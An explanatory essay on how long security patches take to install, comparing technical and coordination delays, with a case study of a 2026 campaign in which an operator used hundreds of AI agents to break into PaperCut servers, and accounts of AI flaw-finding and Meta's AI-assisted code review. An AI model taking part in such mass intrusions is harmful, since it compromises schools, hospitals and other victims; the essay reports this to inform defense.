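# Organizational coordination costs and patching speed in defense against AI-accelerated attacks

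## How a patch reaches a running system, and how fast attackers move

Patching means replacing flawed software on a running system with a corrected version. It is the usual remedy for flaws that let attackers break in. Programmers first find the flaw and write the fix. Then every organization that runs the software has to learn of the fix, test it, schedule downtime, and get the agreement of the people who depend on the system. Artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up attackers, and it can speed up defenders too. If both sides get faster, is defense limited by the technical work of producing a fix, or by the testing, scheduling and approval needed to install it?

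*Patch latency* is the time from the release of a fix to its installation on the systems that need it. Some of that time goes to technical work, and some is *coordination cost*, the time and effort people spend informing, waiting for, persuading and getting consent from one another. The two need different remedies, because a better tool can shorten an engineer's task but can't speed up a request waiting in a manager's inbox unless the manager lets the tool answer it.

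### Five phases between release and protection

In *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022) followed the patching of 1,500 servers at an Australian state health agency. The agency had hired an American multinational to patch the servers' operating systems, and staff from the two organizations met every two weeks to plan the work. The researchers divided the process into five phases, and the agency set a time limit for each.

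Suppose a software maker releases a fix for a serious flaw in the operating system of a hospital's pathology server, which stores laboratory results. The fix and the working hours in this example are invented, but the time limits are the agency's.

In the first phase, a system administrator learns of the patch, reads the maker's notice and downloads the fix. Reading and downloading take half an hour, but the agency allowed two days for this phase because somebody has to notice the announcement first.

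Assessment comes next and must be finished within one week of release. Engineers scan the servers to see which ones have the flaw, a security advisor judges how dangerous it is, and the application owner (the person responsible for the pathology software) points out anything that might break. This takes perhaps three hours of work. The fix also competes with others for the organization's *remediation capacity*, the number of flaws it can fix in a given period. If the fix costs money, the spending may need separate approval. In September 2018 the contractor's quote for upgrading an outdated browser was awaiting approval from one of the agency's teams, and six weeks later a member of staff still had to confirm that the approval had come through.

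In the testing phase, engineers install the fix on a copy of the server, and laboratory staff check that results still display correctly. This takes roughly eight hours of work, and the agency wanted it finished by the end of the second week. If something fails, the engineers may have to ask the software maker for help and wait for the answer.

The agency allowed two weeks for deployment, ending four weeks after release. Installing the fix and restarting the server takes two hours at most, but the restart cuts the laboratory off from its results, so most requests for permission come at this stage. *Change management* is the procedure by which an organization reviews, approves, schedules and records changes to running systems. The health agency had a change manager for this. Many organizations also have a *change advisory board*, a group that must approve changes in advance. The hospital has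 to agree to a *maintenance window*, a period in which staff may interrupt the system. If the date falls in a *change freeze*, a period that allows no ordinary changes, the fix has to wait until the freeze ends. A cautious team with many similar servers will use a *staged rollout*, installing the change on a few machines first and on more only if nothing breaks.

The agency's task log has examples of delays at this point. On 10 May 2019, staff were seeking approval to move one server's maintenance window by a few hours because a nightly backup was slowing the patches down. The entry for 14 June was "no response from the business". Later that year, a change freeze from 15 November to 3 December pushed a hospital's patching out of its normal slot. The contractor's team reported spending 15 to 20 hours a month rebuilding schedules when installations moved off their standard dates.

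In the last phase, verification, staff spend an hour checking that the fix is on the server and that the pathology software runs. The agency expected them to resolve any problems before the next monthly cycle.

In this invented example, the technical work takes about fourteen and a half hours, or two working days, in a process that takes four weeks when nothing goes wrong. A tool that halved the technical work would bring the installation forward by a day. Only measurement can show whether real patching has these proportions. Researchers who measure it often draw a *survival curve*, a graph of the share of flaws still unfixed as time passes. Ideally, they would also know *exposure*, which is the share of systems, or the length of time, for which a flaw is both unpatched and exploitable. To measure that, they need to know how quickly attackers arrive.

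### How fast attackers move

An exploit is a working method of attacking a particular flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers first got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. Exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running.

*Time-to-exploit* is the time from public disclosure of a flaw to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack comes first. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch, which for many products is the day of disclosure. Its average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. It then fell to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access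 in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

Fast patching can still prevent attacks when the average time from patch to first attack is negative, because that average combines two kinds of flaw. A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists, and faster patching can't stop those first attacks. A known flaw (specialists say "n-day") is one that attackers first use after the fix is out. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant analyzed 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 and counted 97 zero-days and 41 known flaws. Each zero-day counts as a negative number, which lowers the average. Suppose attackers first use two flaws 30 days before their patches appear and a third 39 days after. The average is minus seven days, but anyone who installed the third patch within five weeks did so before attacks on that flaw began.

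Averages also hide how uneven the intervals are. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws known to be exploited, the *KEV catalog*. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that in 2025 the median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in that catalog was 5.0 days and the mean was 28.5. The mean was much higher because a minority of flaws took far longer to be added.

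The share of flaws that leave defenders any time at all is a more useful figure here. VulnCheck, a security company, added 884 flaws to its own list of exploited flaws in 2025, while CISA added 245 to its list. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers had used 28.96% of those 884 flaws on or before the day the flaw's CVE, its numbered public record, was published. Not all of these were zero-days, since a fix and a first attack can fall on the same day. Defenders had at least some notice of the remaining 71%.

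The share attacked by publication day fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, as Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reported, though the median time to known exploitation also shortened, from 120 days to 80. The full breakdown of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) is worth setting against the health agency's schedule:

| First known attack | Share of flaws | Would a four-week patch cycle be in time? |
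|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 23% | No |
| 1 to 31 days after | 15% | Mostly not |
| 32 to 365 days after | 32% | Yes |
| More than a year after | 30% | Yes |

An organization that patched within four weeks would therefore have fixed about 61% of these flaws before the first known attack, assuming that each fix came out with the public record. Many take longer. The median time to patch a flaw in the KEV catalog was 43 days in data from the telecom company Verizon, cited in IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Patching faster than four weeks helps mainly with flaws in the 15% band.

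These shares probably make the defenders' position look better than it is, because they depend on when somebody noticed and reported the first attack. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* cautions that, in the 2023 data, the dates of first attacks are often kept secret or given only as a month or a quarter. The same caution applies here.

In another respect, the same shares understate how useful patching is, because they count flaws rather than victims, and a single flaw can have many victims spread over months. Help Net Security reported that at least two groups of attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software as a zero-day in 2025, and that three more groups began using it after Microsoft released patches in late July. The statistics classify that flaw as a zero-day, even though a patch was already available when the later groups attacked.

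### The PaperCut campaign

A campaign in the late summer of 2026 shows both how a patch reaches running systems and how fast attackers move. PaperCut makes software that universities, companies and governments use to track and charge for printing. On Thursday, 27 August, it announced that attackers were already breaking into its customers' servers. *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that a university customer's security team supplied the information that let PaperCut reproduce the problem and write a fix. The two flaws involved therefore began as zero-days, exploited before a fix existed.

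Four days later, one operator, probably Russian-speaking, began using hundreds of AI agents to attack the remaining servers, according to GreyNoise (2026), a company that runs a network of sensors to observe attackers. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps with little supervision. These agents ran on OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The table puts GreyNoise's timeline next to the update log in PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026), with all times in UTC.

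| Time | PaperCut | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 27 Aug, 16:10 | Releases first emergency patch | |
| 28 Aug, 10:42 | Releases second emergency patch | |
| 31 Aug, 14:44 | | Starts from an empty workspace |
| 31 Aug, 18:39 | | Breaks into the first real victim, in Australia |
| 31 Aug, 21:00 | | Has full control of that victim's network |
| 1 Sept, 08:22 | Releases third emergency patch | |
| 1 Sept, 08:30 | | Launches the mass campaign |
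| 2 Sept, 15:45 | | Makes the last recorded break-in |
| 10 Sept, 04:00 | Releases fully tested versions | |

The agents broke into 11 organizations in the first 26 seconds of the mass campaign and 78 in the first hour. By the end they had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 named organizations in 48 countries. Eight of the victims were in health and social care and 204 were schools or universities, a concentration GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base. The attacker collected login credentials from 280 victims but took full control of the network at only 12. The operator had not followed up on every break-in when GreyNoise last looked, so that last number doesn't measure what the agents could do.

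GreyNoise also logged the attacker's software stopping to ask its operator for permission to continue, at 16:04 on the first afternoon. The next step came five minutes later, whereas staff at the Australian health agency waited five weeks for an answer about a maintenance window. The comparison is a little unfair, since the attacker had no laboratory to keep running and nobody to answer to if a step went wrong, but it illustrates how little coordination cost a lone operator bears.

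Customers had four days and sixteen hours, including a weekend, between the first patch and the mass campaign. On the health agency's schedule, the patch would still have been in assessment when the campaign began. An organization meeting the three-day deadline that CISA now sets for the most dangerous flaws would have installed an emergency patch in time, but might not have been fully protected. According to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026), the first and second emergency patches did not fully protect customers, and the third came out eight minutes before the mass campaign started. Some of the delay therefore came from the technical work of writing a complete fix, which hospitals and universities could not have shortened by approving patches faster.

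The hurried patches caused problems. The third fixed two faults introduced by earlier emergency patches, including one that broke a common login method. All of the emergency builds carried the same version number as the unpatched software, so the warning notice inside the product could not distinguish patched servers from unpatched ones, which made patching harder to verify. The Irish government's cybersecurity center, NCSC Ireland (2026), told organizations to install the updates "with the highest priority, after thorough testing". PaperCut released its thoroughly tested version two weeks after the first warning and more than a week after the mass break-ins.

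From the start, PaperCut had urged customers to block access to the server from the public internet, which is quicker than patching because it takes only a firewall change. Like patching, this needs someone's consent if people print from outside the building, but it does not depend on the quality of the patch.

### What was already true before AI agents

Attackers were overtaking patching before the PaperCut case. Greig recalls that ransomware gangs and an Iranian state-backed group exploited an earlier flaw in the same product in 2023, and Mandiant's average for that year was already down to five days. Rapid7 (2024) reported that its yearly median time from disclosure to attack had stayed under ten days since it began tracking the figure several years before. A four-week patch cycle was already too slow for flaws like these when people still wrote every exploit by hand.

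Companies that sell security services disagree about what AI had added to attacks by the end of 2025. Verizon wrote, in an announcement quoted by IT Brew, that AI was shrinking the window for defense "from months to mere hours". Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting arm, does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI and blames most successful intrusions on ordinary human and systemic failures. Mandiant's position is easier to reconcile with the counts. Garrity found that attackers began exploiting roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 and 194 in his comparison figures for 2024 and 2025, even though the number of newly published flaws had jumped by 45% over the previous half-year.

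But those counts stop in June, so they cover only the first weeks after stronger AI models appeared that spring. Later reports describe individual cases, but they suggest that attacks are getting faster. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer who found that AI agents could locate a flaw from a rough idea of what it was, before the public patch was available. An attacker who can do the same needs only a rumor and can begin while developers are still discussing the fix.

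## The case for speeding the technical work

The strongest reason to use AI for technical work is that it can help software makers remove flaws before a product ships, so customers such as hospitals never have to schedule downtime to fix them. Writing patches faster does little to reduce exposure while organizations take weeks to install them. Better technical work also saves effort on products already in use. A complete first fix, for example, would have spared PaperCut's customers the second and third emergency patches.

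### How a thorough search disarms attackers

Timothée Chauvin argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that attackers and defenders have each searched only a small part of existing code, because reading code for flaws is slow, skilled work and there are too few people to do it. Attackers can use only the flaws they have found and defenders have not. When both sides search small parts independently, they rarely find the same flaws, so attackers can use nearly all the ones they discover.

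*Fuzzing*, an older kind of automation that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, did not change this. Engineers have to set it up separately for each program, so much critical software has barely been fuzzed, and fuzzing misses many types of flaw. An AI model can read almost any code with little preparation. That lets defenders search nearly everything, and as they come close to finding every flaw, attackers run out of zero-days. If software makers then run the same search on new code before release, new zero-days don't replace the old ones.

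An example with invented numbers helps show what the argument depends on. Suppose a body of software contains 1,000 severe flaws. Defenders find a share *D* of them, and attackers independently find a share *A*. Attackers then know of 1,000 × *A* × (1 − *D*) flaws that defenders don't.

| Defenders find | Attackers find | Flaws left to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90 |
| 80% | 10% | 20 |
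| 80% | 80% | 160 |
| 98% | 98% | 20 |

If only defenders have good tools, attackers lose most of their stock of flaws. If both sides have them, attackers can end up with more flaws than they started with, because they find far more and defenders still miss one in five. If the tools are equally good and the two sides search independently, each side would have to find over 90% of the flaws before attackers were worse off than in the first row.

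Chauvin answers this in a footnote. He expects attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same model to find mostly the same flaws. Attackers would then also miss the flaws that defenders miss, so 80% could be enough. Defenders also benefit if they get the best models first, but that lead is short. According to Aspen Digital, the UK's AI Security Institute judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was only four to seven months behind the most advanced models.

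Chauvin estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic gave to selected defenders in April 2026, together with earlier models and methods, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code that Mythos Preview reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws as this one did. He reasons that nobody had searched most of this code before, and that severe flaws tend to be easy to spot for anyone who reads the right lines. He makes exceptions for a few kinds, such as errors that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order, and he is least sure about weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. He calls the estimate his best guess, and no one can check it until better models have reviewed the same code.

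### What AI has found and fixed

From 2023 to 2025, the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether machines could do the whole technical job. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real software without human help. The organizers planted most of the flaws so that they could count how many the systems missed. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 in the August 2025 final.

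DARPA reported that the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, which implies a total of 63 flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total as 70, which lowers the rates to 77% and 61%. Either way, the systems did much better than in the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37% and patched 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and a completed task cost about $152.

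The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They wrote patches for 11, all in Java programs, but for none of the six in C programs. Forty-five minutes is less than any phase of the health agency's schedule, but the contest required only that a system produce a patch, not that a maintainer accept it or a customer install it. DARPA later paid the finalists to take their systems to real projects and tracked how they dealt with the maintainers. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

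Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, works on a much larger scale. Its founding partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), an update from May, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, and that several were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Users could get all of those fixes in one update, so a large rise in fixes need not mean an equal rise in installations.

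By October the total was far higher, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July. Outsiders can't check most of this count because partners often fix their own products without announcing it, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking the public to trust it.

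The open-source part of the project is easier to follow because Anthropic scans the code itself and publishes running totals. Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and much of it depends on a few *maintainers*, often volunteers, who decide what goes into it. The table compares the May figures with the latest ones from Anthropic (2026). Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

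| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported privately to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for one tripled because reports arrived much faster than fixes. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws. Anthropic explained then that many reports were recent, that some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and that its reports were adding to an already overloaded system. The first explanation has weakened with time. In November the company acknowledged that it had reported some serious flaws more than 90 days earlier and still had not made them public.

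VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. Its author, Patrick Garrity, counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, about a third of the number in the company's summary. He also found that attackers had used just two of the 442 flaws he could trace to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that the fixes arrived in time. Both companies have a commercial interest in how these findings are judged, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells data on which flaws matter.

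Other companies are building similar tools. TechInformed reports that OpenAI launched one called Aardvark in late 2025 and that Microsoft and Amazon use AI agents internally to find and repair flaws. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google's Project Zero team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

### Each fix shows attackers the flaw

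Most of these discoveries concern software that people already use, which raises a serious objection to speeding the technical work. To fix a flaw in a shipped product, the maker has to publish new code. An attacker can compare the new version with the old one and use the changed lines to locate the flaw. This used to take skill and patience. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an exploit.

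Finding flaws faster raises the risk for anyone who installs fixes late. Suppose a software maker publishes ten security fixes a month and a hospital takes a month to install each one. At any moment, the hospital's software has about ten flaws that attackers can look up. If AI helps the maker publish fifty fixes a month and the hospital still takes a month to install each one, that number rises to about fifty. Bundling the fixes into one update saves the hospital work, but the flaws stay open just as long if the update still takes a month to install.

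Sean Atkinson, head of information security at the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, makes this objection in *Security Stagflation*. He argues that AI has made flaws easy to find, while people still have to check fixes, schedule them and confirm that users have installed them. But he also reports that only about 7% of the flaws published in 2026 are known to be exploited or have an estimated chance of exploitation above 10%. In the example, that would leave the hospital with three or four dangerous flaws among the fifty, which softens the objection.

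That 7% may not last. Chauvin notes that CISA added about 240 flaws to the KEV catalog in 2025, while some 4,000 flaws published that year were rated critical. He thinks attackers left most of the critical ones alone because they lacked the time to write exploits, and AI gives them that time.

Leaving the flaws unfound would hardly be safer if attackers are running similar searches. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that different parties are increasingly finding the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two Anthropic findings marked as duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 in November. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, but Garrity had predicted that other people would find and fix these flaws while they were pending. This overlap supports Chauvin's hope that defenders can find what attackers find, but it also means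 that an unpatched flaw won't stay secret for long.

### Coordination before a patch exists

Glasswing shows that much of the delay from coordination comes before customers receive a patch. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses in 2026, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, compared with the 97 that open-source maintainers had fixed by then. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of flaws may differ in severity. But Anthropic attributes the gap largely to the fact that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually pass through volunteers and a formal process of private reporting.

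Work piles up at several points in that process. After the model produces a candidate, one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, judges how severe it is and writes a report. The maintainer must then read the report, agree that the flaw is real, and write or approve a fix. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of those, but only 1,862 had gone on to maintainers by this route. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without the outside check, and some of those may be false alarms. The company says human review is the step that limits the rate.

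Skipping the review moves the work to the maintainers. Anthropic also offers a free service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck looked at 34 such reports to curl, a widely used data transfer tool. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine. Disagreement over severity adds to the load, because time spent downgrading urgent reports is time taken from the rest. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, calculated that where both the model and the maintainer had rated a flaw, the model rated 91.5% of them high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

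Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, compared with 45 minutes in DARPA's contest. Anthropic now agrees on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch. The volume of reports has also overwhelmed other parts of the reporting system. Atkinson says that curl stopped paying rewards for reports after poor and AI-assisted ones swamped its reviewers, and that the company HackerOne paused submissions to a program that rewards people for finding open-source flaws.

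Money and tools can relieve some of this. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to automate patching, according to TNW (2026). A person still has to approve every patch that Anthropic's scanning service proposes.

#### Deadlines and secrecy

People who find software flaws usually report them privately to the maker and agree to delay publishing the details so the maker has time to write a fix. For years the standard delay was 90 days, on the assumption that nobody else would find the same flaw in the meantime. Two large organizations that find flaws abandoned that assumption within days of each other in November 2026.

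| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Zero | 90 days to fix, plus 30 days for users to install | 90 days from the report in all; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, 45 for others |

Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about how much secrecy helps once a patch is out. Silvanovich argues that withholding details for 30 days while users install the patch no longer protects them, because attackers can read the patch, and that the delay may give users a false sense of safety. Anthropic will still withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch, down from 45.

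Project Zero also wanted to reduce its own coordination work. Its staff often had to contact a maker several times about a single flaw to agree on whether it had been fixed, and with several new flaws a week this was becoming unmanageable. It will now publish the details on the set day whether or not the flaw is fixed. Makers that Google consulted about the change warned that shortening the disclosure period immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also feared that Project Zero's reports would take priority over more dangerous ones from other people, and that some companies would stop trying to meet the deadline. Google chose to shorten the period in stages. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that can be fixed only by changing a shared technical standard.

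Shorter deadlines don't help if word of the flaw gets out in the first week. Open-source developers often keep a flaw under *embargo*, meaning that a small group prepares the fix privately and everyone releases it on the same day. This requires telling the people who write the fix, test it, and package the software for others. Working together makes the fix better tested, but each extra person who knows about the flaw could leak a hint of it. The maintainer quoted by Schneier, who works on the programming language OCaml, had agents that could find a flaw from a rough idea of it. The developer Simon Willison credits the maintainer with pointing out that embargoes as now practiced look incompatible with discovery at this speed, and adds that open-source communities will need new processes if flaws can become exploits so fast.

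A reader of Schneier's post summarized some of the OCaml maintainer's proposals, including developing fixes in private and releasing software continuously. Continuous releases would leave less time between fix and release for a rumor to spread, but would give users more updates to install.

### The reply that this is a transition

Supporters of the technical approach accept most of this but argue that the problem is temporary. Anthropic calls the present an "interim period", in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Chauvin expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult and defenders to have the advantage after that. Shipped software contains a large but finite number of old flaws. Once software makers have fixed them and are checking new code before release, they will issue fewer patches, so attackers will have fewer chances to learn about flaws from patches.

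For this to work, makers have to catch flaws before release faster than they create new ones. Many Glasswing partners already use the model for such checks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), but the company gives no count of the flaws they stopped, which leaves the most valuable part of the case the least measured. AI also adds to the problem because it now writes much of the code. The Hacker News cites research by the security company Veracode in which about 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk. A second model might catch many of these risks before release if somebody runs it and acts on the results.

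Maintainers also have to work through the backlog. Between 22 May and 2 November they patched 532 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, a little over three a day. At that pace, the 4,458 still open would take almost four years to patch, well past the end of Chauvin's transition, even if no new reports came in. The actual time should be shorter, because some of those reports are duplicates or false alarms and some fixes go unannounced. AI-written patches could shorten it further if maintainers trust them enough to approve them quickly.

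Finally, users have to install the fixes for everything that has already shipped. Chauvin expects most of the trouble at this step, because people who delay will be running software with flaws that each patch has just revealed, and some older devices can't be updated at all. Pre-release search doesn't help secure a hospital server that is already in service. During the transition, its owners will be able to patch it only as fast as they can test and approve the fixes.

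## The case for using AI on testing and approval

In the invented example of the pathology server, halving the waiting would bring the installation forward by almost two weeks, while halving the technical work would bring it forward by only a day. That difference is the main argument for using AI on testing, scheduling and approval.

### What AI could do at each step

An AI agent could shorten the first week of the health agency's schedule by reading each security notice as it appears, comparing it with the list of installed software, and looking up who owns every affected system. Daniel Bechenea, a security manager at Pentest-Tools, says in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* that AI tools can help match patches to systems and identify the most urgent patches. Rik Ferguson of Forescout adds that they can help generate tests and check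 that patches work. Both work for security companies, and ITPro gives no measurements to support their claims. Both also stress that an organization needs an accurate inventory first, and an agent can't contact a system's owner if nobody has recorded who that is.

The case for using AI on the remaining steps rests mostly on reasoning about what AI agents can do. During testing, an agent could record the searches laboratory staff make on an ordinary morning, repeat them overnight on a patched copy of the server, and show staff only the results that differ. That would save some of the eight hours of testing and, more importantly, the days spent waiting for staff to be free. But the agent would miss faults in functions nobody used that morning.

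Next, somebody has to write a change request, which describes the change, what might break and how to undo it. An agent could draft one in minutes from the scan and the test results. Making the request complete would save even more time, because if a board that meets every two weeks sends it back with a question, the patch waits another two weeks. If the hospital trusted an AI estimate of the patch's risk, a patch it rated safe could skip the board.

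The time spent agreeing on a maintenance window looks like the easiest delay to shorten. An AI agent with access to the laboratory's rota, the backup timetable and the freeze calendar could propose a time that doesn't conflict with any of them, which might have spared the health agency's contractor some of its monthly rescheduling. An agent would help less when nobody at the hospital answers, because it could send reminders or try a deputy, but a person would still have to reply.

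During a staged rollout, an AI agent could watch the first few servers around the clock and start the next group as soon as they looked healthy, where a human team might wait until Monday. If errors appeared, it could restore the old version within minutes. A faulty patch does less harm when it can be reversed quickly, so a hospital has less reason to delay installing patches. But restoring the old version also brings back the flaw the patch was meant to fix, so the hospital would still need another way to protect the server.

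### Meta's Diff Risk Score

The best-measured example is risk scoring at Meta. Meta's engineers change its software constantly, and a small fraction of those changes cause outages. At busy times such as Black Friday, the company used to freeze important parts of its code. Experts listed the files that mattered most, and engineers had to justify any change to those files or wait.

*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) checked the experts' list against past outages. The list would have held back 27% of changes and caught 38% of those that caused an outage. A statistical model that held back the same number of changes would have caught 61%. The model used facts such as how many files a change touched and whether those files had been involved in an outage before.

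Meta calls this kind of model Diff Risk Score, because it uses the word "diff" for a code change. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested a version built on a language model. They started with a model that Meta had trained on its own code and past changes, then trained it further on changes labeled 1 if they had caused a serious incident and 0 if not. The model's input is the new change's title, the author's test plan and the altered lines. The risk score is the probability the model assigns to the label 1. Managers decide what share of changes to hold back, starting with the riskiest.

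The researchers tested the models on about 181,000 changes from July to October 2023, of which 305 had caused incidents. Holding back a random share of changes would catch about the same share of incidents.

| Changes held back | Incidents caught by statistical model | Incidents caught by language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (weekends) | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% (medium caution) | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% (busiest periods) | 84.6% | 88.5% |

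At the strictest setting, the language model would have missed about 35 incidents among the 90,500 changes it let through, or one in 2,600, compared with one in 600 for all changes. It would also have held back another 90,500 changes, of which only about 270 (0.3%) would have caused an incident. A company that wants to relax a freeze needs to find a large group of safe changes, and the score is good for that, though it is a poor way to identify a dangerous change.

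Meta tried this in real freezes with statistical versions of the score. Over three days of record traffic in July 2023, the model flagged 26% of changes. Engineers released a third of those anyway by giving an accepted reason, and Meta had no major outages. In that year's winter freeze, the model flagged 16%. Mockus and colleagues report that Meta released 42% more changes than in the previous winter's freeze and had 52% fewer outages, or about a third as many outages per change. The comparison had no control group, so other improvements at Meta may explain part of the drop.

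Meta (2025) later reported that during a single sensitive period in 2024 it released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked. It says the effect on its services was minimal but doesn't say how many incidents followed. By then the company had found 19 uses for its risk tools.

### From relaxing freezes to skipping review

Meta has since used the score to approve some changes without a human reviewer, because faster technical work had overloaded its reviewers. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the average change more than doubled in size. They attribute over 80% of the growth to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes that a colleague reviewed within a day was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

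Their system, RADAR, puts each change through several checks:

- **Fixed rules** exclude open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, and anything that already requires an extra review.
- **The risk score** must be low enough. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify. The limit is 20% for most AI tools and 50% for AI tools with a strong safety record.
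- **A language model** reads the change and approves it only if it rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher and detects no sign of danger, such as a security weakness.

Changes written by AI then wait for a set period in which a person can still reject them. Meta also caps how many changes each AI tool can release in a day.

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. Engineers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the usual rate. Much of the difference may arise because RADAR handles only changes that already look safe. Median review time, including the wait for review, was 35% shorter than with human reviewers, but this figure is also an estimate because Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

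In a randomized trial, Meta tested a more modest use of AI, finding the right person to ask. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, covers over 15,000 changes whose scores put them in the riskiest 5%. For a random selection of these, a model chose an extra reviewer who knew the code, and a change's author saw a warning if they tried to release it without approval from a suitable expert. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason. The share of changes that authors brought below the high-risk line rose by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%. This is encouraging for hospitals because finding the right person is a large part of their problem too. However, the researchers measured success with Meta's own risk score, and a lower score may not mean fewer incidents.

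Other evidence of companies relaxing freezes is weaker. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed technology company that has also replaced freezes with a more flexible system, but that company may be Meta, whose engineers also call changes "diffs".

### Why a supplier's patch is harder to score

None of the Meta studies measured patch latency. They concern a company's own code before release, whereas a hospital mostly installs software that somebody else wrote.

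Meta's language model could read every changed line of code and was trained on past changes, including 1,981 known to have caused incidents. A hospital usually receives a finished program and a short notice, without the source code. It could use AI to compare the old and new versions, as attackers do, but that would show only what changed in the supplier's product. The hospital mainly needs to know how the change will affect its own pathology software and settings. It also has few past failures to learn from. If it installed 500 patches a year and one in a hundred caused trouble, it would need almost 400 years to collect as many examples as Meta had.

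Meta can also hold back one risky change and release the rest. A supplier's monthly update may combine dozens of fixes, which the hospital has to accept or refuse together.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), by researchers at Amazon's Prime Video, addresses part of this problem. It describes a model that scores a change's risk from the code alone, with no record of who wrote it, so it can work on a project with no history. A language model extracts features of the change and a conventional model estimates the risk from them, because language models did worse when they made the whole assessment themselves. This approach could suit open-source patches, but it needs the source code.

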